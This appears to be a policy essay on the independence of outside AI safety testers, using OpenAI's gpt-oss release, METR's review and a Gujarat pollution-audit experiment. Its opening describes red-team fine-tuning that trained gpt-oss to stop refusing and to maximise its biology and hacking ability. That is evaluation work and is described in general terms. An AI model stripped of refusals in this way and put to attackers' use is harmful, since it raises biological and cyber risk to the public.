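OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is a useful case because both OpenAI and one of its outside reviewers published accounts of the testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before release. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

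The researchers first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another in hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

In biology, much of the gain came from removing refusals. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. The fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical know-how, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was roughly level with o3.

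The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The extra training achieved little, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, so these results suggested that gpt-oss was below it too. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the danger from open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close.

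Wallace and colleagues admit that a determined attacker might do better. Their training data was limited, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their fine-tuned model with rivals that nobody had fine-tuned in the same way. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which counts against OpenAI's conclusion.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI decides where "High" begins and o3 wasn't far below it. According to METR, o3 had outscored the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The judgement that o3 was below "High" therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which asks a model to correct faulty laboratory procedures.

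Because a weak test can suit a developer, outside reviewers are useful for checking how hard it tried.

### METR's review

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed model. The reviewers also had a one-hour meeting with the paper's authors. After receiving the reviewers' advice, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

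METR describes the scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider recommendations that helped bring out the model's dangerous abilities or added further tests. The recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A study of novices attempting real laboratory work with the model's help, for example, would almost certainly have taken too long.

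METR didn't assess the model as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also didn't ask what might happen if someone with more resources than its imagined attacker retrained the model, such as a biology start-up that then published its own version.

Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Of the 17, seven were about ways to bring out more of the model's abilities, six were proposals for further tests, three were requests for information, and one was a suggested safeguard.

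Several led to improvements. For instance, OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA, corrected a version of the test that had overstated models' scores, and reran it. It also published results that helped show whether models were refusing to answer or unable to.

According to METR, OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's own table adds up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR classed the sixth as partly addressed, and counting it as adopted may explain OpenAI's total of nine. In the model card, OpenAI combines the recommendations from all three reviewers and says it acted on 11 of 22.

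OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to state clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". It answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately but couldn't check whether the results crossed those thresholds.

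Another reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI reasonably kept the test, since removing it would have left a gap. But OpenAI also said that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI did require one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft when discussing the recommendation for clear criteria, which it thought OpenAI had not fully met. OpenAI had METR remove the comparison because it considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore have less evidence about OpenAI's response to that recommendation, and they know about the removal only because METR mentioned it in a footnote.

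OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the limits, approved METR's account and decided which advice to take. METR doesn't mention a fee in its account, but even if it worked unpaid, OpenAI still had a great deal of control over the review.

The review probably improved the tests, and METR was able to criticise OpenAI in public. But METR's involvement was not an endorsement of the release, because METR never considered whether OpenAI should release the model.

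### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published three months after the release, includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. The excerpts are illustrative, so an individual contract may differ.

Assessors may use their work for research and education if the use isn't commercial and doesn't reveal confidential information. They must first submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts include no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no appeal process if it refuses.

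"Confidential information" includes the assessor's own work for OpenAI, the terms of the agreement and anything an unreleased model produces. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality lasts two years, which is long compared with how long a language model stays in use, and it doesn't end then for trade secrets.

That excerpt also exempts non-commercial research results from confidentiality if they come from a version OpenAI has made generally available. Once gpt-oss was public, an assessor could therefore repeat an attack on the released weights and publish the new result with fewer restrictions. The assessor still couldn't freely publish what it had seen in a draft paper or in an unreleased version of the model.

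OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says some decline. It also states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results" of an assessment. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, paying an assessor more for a favourable report. But the policy covers payment for the current job and doesn't guarantee the assessor another one.

OpenAI also says it invited outsiders to review its gpt-oss tests, rather than run their own, because the tests needed equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. That is a fair reason, and a review of the method was far better than nothing, but the reviewers had to take OpenAI's word for how it ran the final experiments.

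### Repeat work and reputation

A tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its findings. It can do this without lying, by describing a serious flaw as an edge case, stopping its search once it has enough for a respectable report, or putting the worst example in an appendix.

Suppose a testing firm makes a profit of 1 on each job. If its reports are gentle, the developer rehires it 80% of the time, so the firm can expect 0.8/0.2 = 4 further jobs. If its reports are harsh, the developer rehires it 50% of the time, so it can expect 0.5/0.5 = 1. If honest reports would be harsh, writing them therefore reduces the firm's expected profit by 3.

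Now suppose the firm would lose 20 jobs with other clients if somebody exposed it as too gentle. If the chance of exposure is 10%, it loses 2 jobs on average, and gentle reports still leave it better off. If the chance is 50%, it loses 10 on average, and honesty is much the better policy. The two policies are equal at 15%.

These figures are invented, but they show that a tester's reputation will keep it honest when it has plenty of other work to lose and outsiders have a good chance of catching it. Open weights improve that chance because anyone can attack the same version of the model. But outsiders can see what the tester missed only if its report is public, and the two contractors' reports on IBM's Granite are not.

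Even a public report may not be enough to tell whether the tester was independent. Good testers miss things, so a flaw found later doesn't prove that the tester went easy on the developer.

Publication can also protect an honest tester more directly. If METR had been allowed to give its findings only to OpenAI, OpenAI could have ignored the criticism of its thresholds without the public knowing. OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work on its models after OpenAI reviewed it. Those publications show that OpenAI permits some criticism, but they can't show what testers left out because they expected OpenAI to object, or whether other reports went unpublished.

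The form of payment also affects a tester's independence. A bounty hunter earns money by finding flaws, so has more reason to exaggerate them than to play them down. A tester who is paid a fixed fee and may be hired again is the most likely to write a lenient report.

A developer can get mild reports even from honest testers. Some testers are less skilled than others, or prefer attacks that the model happens to resist. If a developer keeps hiring whoever found the least last time, it will end up with reassuring reports.

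### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them all.

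The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900. Plants under the usual system reported paying about $480 on average.
3. They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
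4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had matched the engineers' more closely.

To check auditors' reports under the usual system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors at these plants reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, often just below it.

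The four changes together cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings. The regulator often cut off a serious offender's electricity or water.

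Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say exactly how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that some of the other changes would work alone. For instance, if a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, a plant can keep looking for a lenient auditor.

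Gujarat later adopted much of the package. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines required random assignment and checks on auditors' work. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the revised scheme, dated January 2015, included a fee set in advance.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

The experiment shows convincingly that paid inspectors can respond to who hires them and who checks their work, but it doesn't measure how much commissioned AI testers distort their findings. The Gujarat auditors sold cheap audits to buyers who mostly wanted the paperwork, while a developer may want to know what is wrong with its model. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

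Pollution is also easier to check than a model's safety. Engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two good red teams can find different flaws in the same model. The law sets pollution limits, while AI developers set their own, and OpenAI hasn't published the one METR asked about.

Open-weight models are in one respect easier to check than a factory's emissions, because the weights stay the same while emissions change from day to day. A second team that reran the first team's attacks would expose false figures, but it would not discover attacks that the first team never tried.

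Someone could check whether a tester was looking hard enough by planting a known flaw in a private copy of the model and seeing whether the tester reported it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. The flaw would have to be realistic, or testers might learn to recognise the planted ones.

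Reputation may also work better in AI testing than it did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues think it gives better incentives in markets with only a few inspectors, and they found some evidence that even Gujarat's auditors could charge more if they had a reputation for accuracy. But they don't think reputation is enough. They point to American financial markets, where a few large firms dominated auditing and credit rating and still produced unreliable reports. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

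The largest difference is that in Gujarat a regulator received the readings and could punish the plants, which is why they cleaned up. If an AI tester sends an honest report only to the developer, nobody else can make the developer act on it, so more honest testing might change much less.

### Comparing the remedies

Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI testing, so the table below compares the main remedies by how each would work.

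| Remedy | What the developer no longer controls | What it still controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The tester's pay | Choice of tester, scope and publication, unless the fund's rules cover them | Someone has to collect the money and run the fund |
| Assigned testers | Choice of tester | Scope and publication, unless the rules cover them | There are few qualified testers, and some work for rivals |
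| Government institutes | The tester's pay, and the scope once the weights are public | Access before release | Governments have interests of their own |
| Guaranteed publication rights | Whether the findings come out | Choice of tester, scope and pay | Some details really should stay private |
| Uncommissioned tests of released weights | Everything except its own repairs | Unreleased versions and internal records | They come after release, and someone else has to pay |

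Pooled funding is the most obvious answer to worries about money. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund would pay testers a set fee. Pooling would do little by itself, because a developer could still choose a tester it expected to be lenient. The fee would also have to cover serious work, which Gujarat's old prices for environmental audits did not.

Assigning testers deals with this problem directly. An outside body could draw them from a list of qualified specialists, excluding anyone who works for a competitor. The list is needed because a pure lottery would be a poor way to match a model with a biologist. Testers also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an inspector has to learn a lot about each client.

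Government institutes are publicly funded, and some have access to classified knowledge about weapons. OpenAI says it works with the American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI. An institute usually needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but it can test released weights without it, as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 showed.

Guaranteed publication rights would be the easiest remedy to adopt, because a developer could write them into its next contract. The developer might get 30 days to correct errors and remove trade secrets or dangerous instructions. After that, the tester could publish, marking each cut and giving the reason for it. METR did something similar when it disclosed the edit that OpenAI required, and a contract could make such disclosure a right. The tester might still hold back in the hope of more work, so publication rights would work best alongside assigned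 testers.

Under all of these remedies, the developer still has the final say over what to fix. A law could change that, but in a voluntary system outsiders can usually expect at most a public reply to each recommendation. OpenAI partly provided this for gpt-oss by listing the changes it had made and explaining why it rejected three urgent recommendations.

### Testing without a commission

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can test the model and publish the results without the developer's permission, subject to the licence and the law. A tester of a closed model is usually a customer, and depends on the developer for access even if the developer doesn't pay them.

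Developers did not pay for several of the most informative tests of 2026, including SaferAI's of GLM-5.2, Mindgard's of Kimi 2.6, and the Waterloo and FAR.AI team's of 21 models. A developer paying for the work would have had an obvious reason to prefer a narrower study or a result that drew less attention.

A tester that is independent of the developer can still have other interests, such as Cisco's interest in selling its products. Some testers also work for one developer and publish findings about another. Irregular, which tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had earlier assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, a competitor. Nothing suggests that this affected its results, but readers should know about it.

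Uncommissioned testers can't see most of what METR saw. They can study the released version of gpt-oss-120b, but not the draft paper, the trial run on o4-mini or the specialist training data. OpenAI also kept the dangerous fine-tuned versions private, for good reason. An outsider could try to recreate them, but would need a lot of money and wouldn't have OpenAI's training software.

Internal records are even harder to reach. A tester can't learn from the weights which flaws the developer knew about, which warnings it rejected or what risk limits it set before seeing the results. That requires access to documents and staff, which only the developer or a legal authority can grant.

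Uncommissioned tests of released weights also come too late to change or delay the release, which commissioned testers may still be able to do.

The two kinds of test are therefore most useful together. If a commissioned tester publishes its methods and results, outsiders can repeat a sample of its tests on the released weights, much as the engineers repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. The tester would know that someone might check its work, but not which parts. For this to work, the report would have to identify the tested version and describe any differences from the released one. Wallace and colleagues, for example, tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, so their figures don't exactly match the model card's, which come from the released version.
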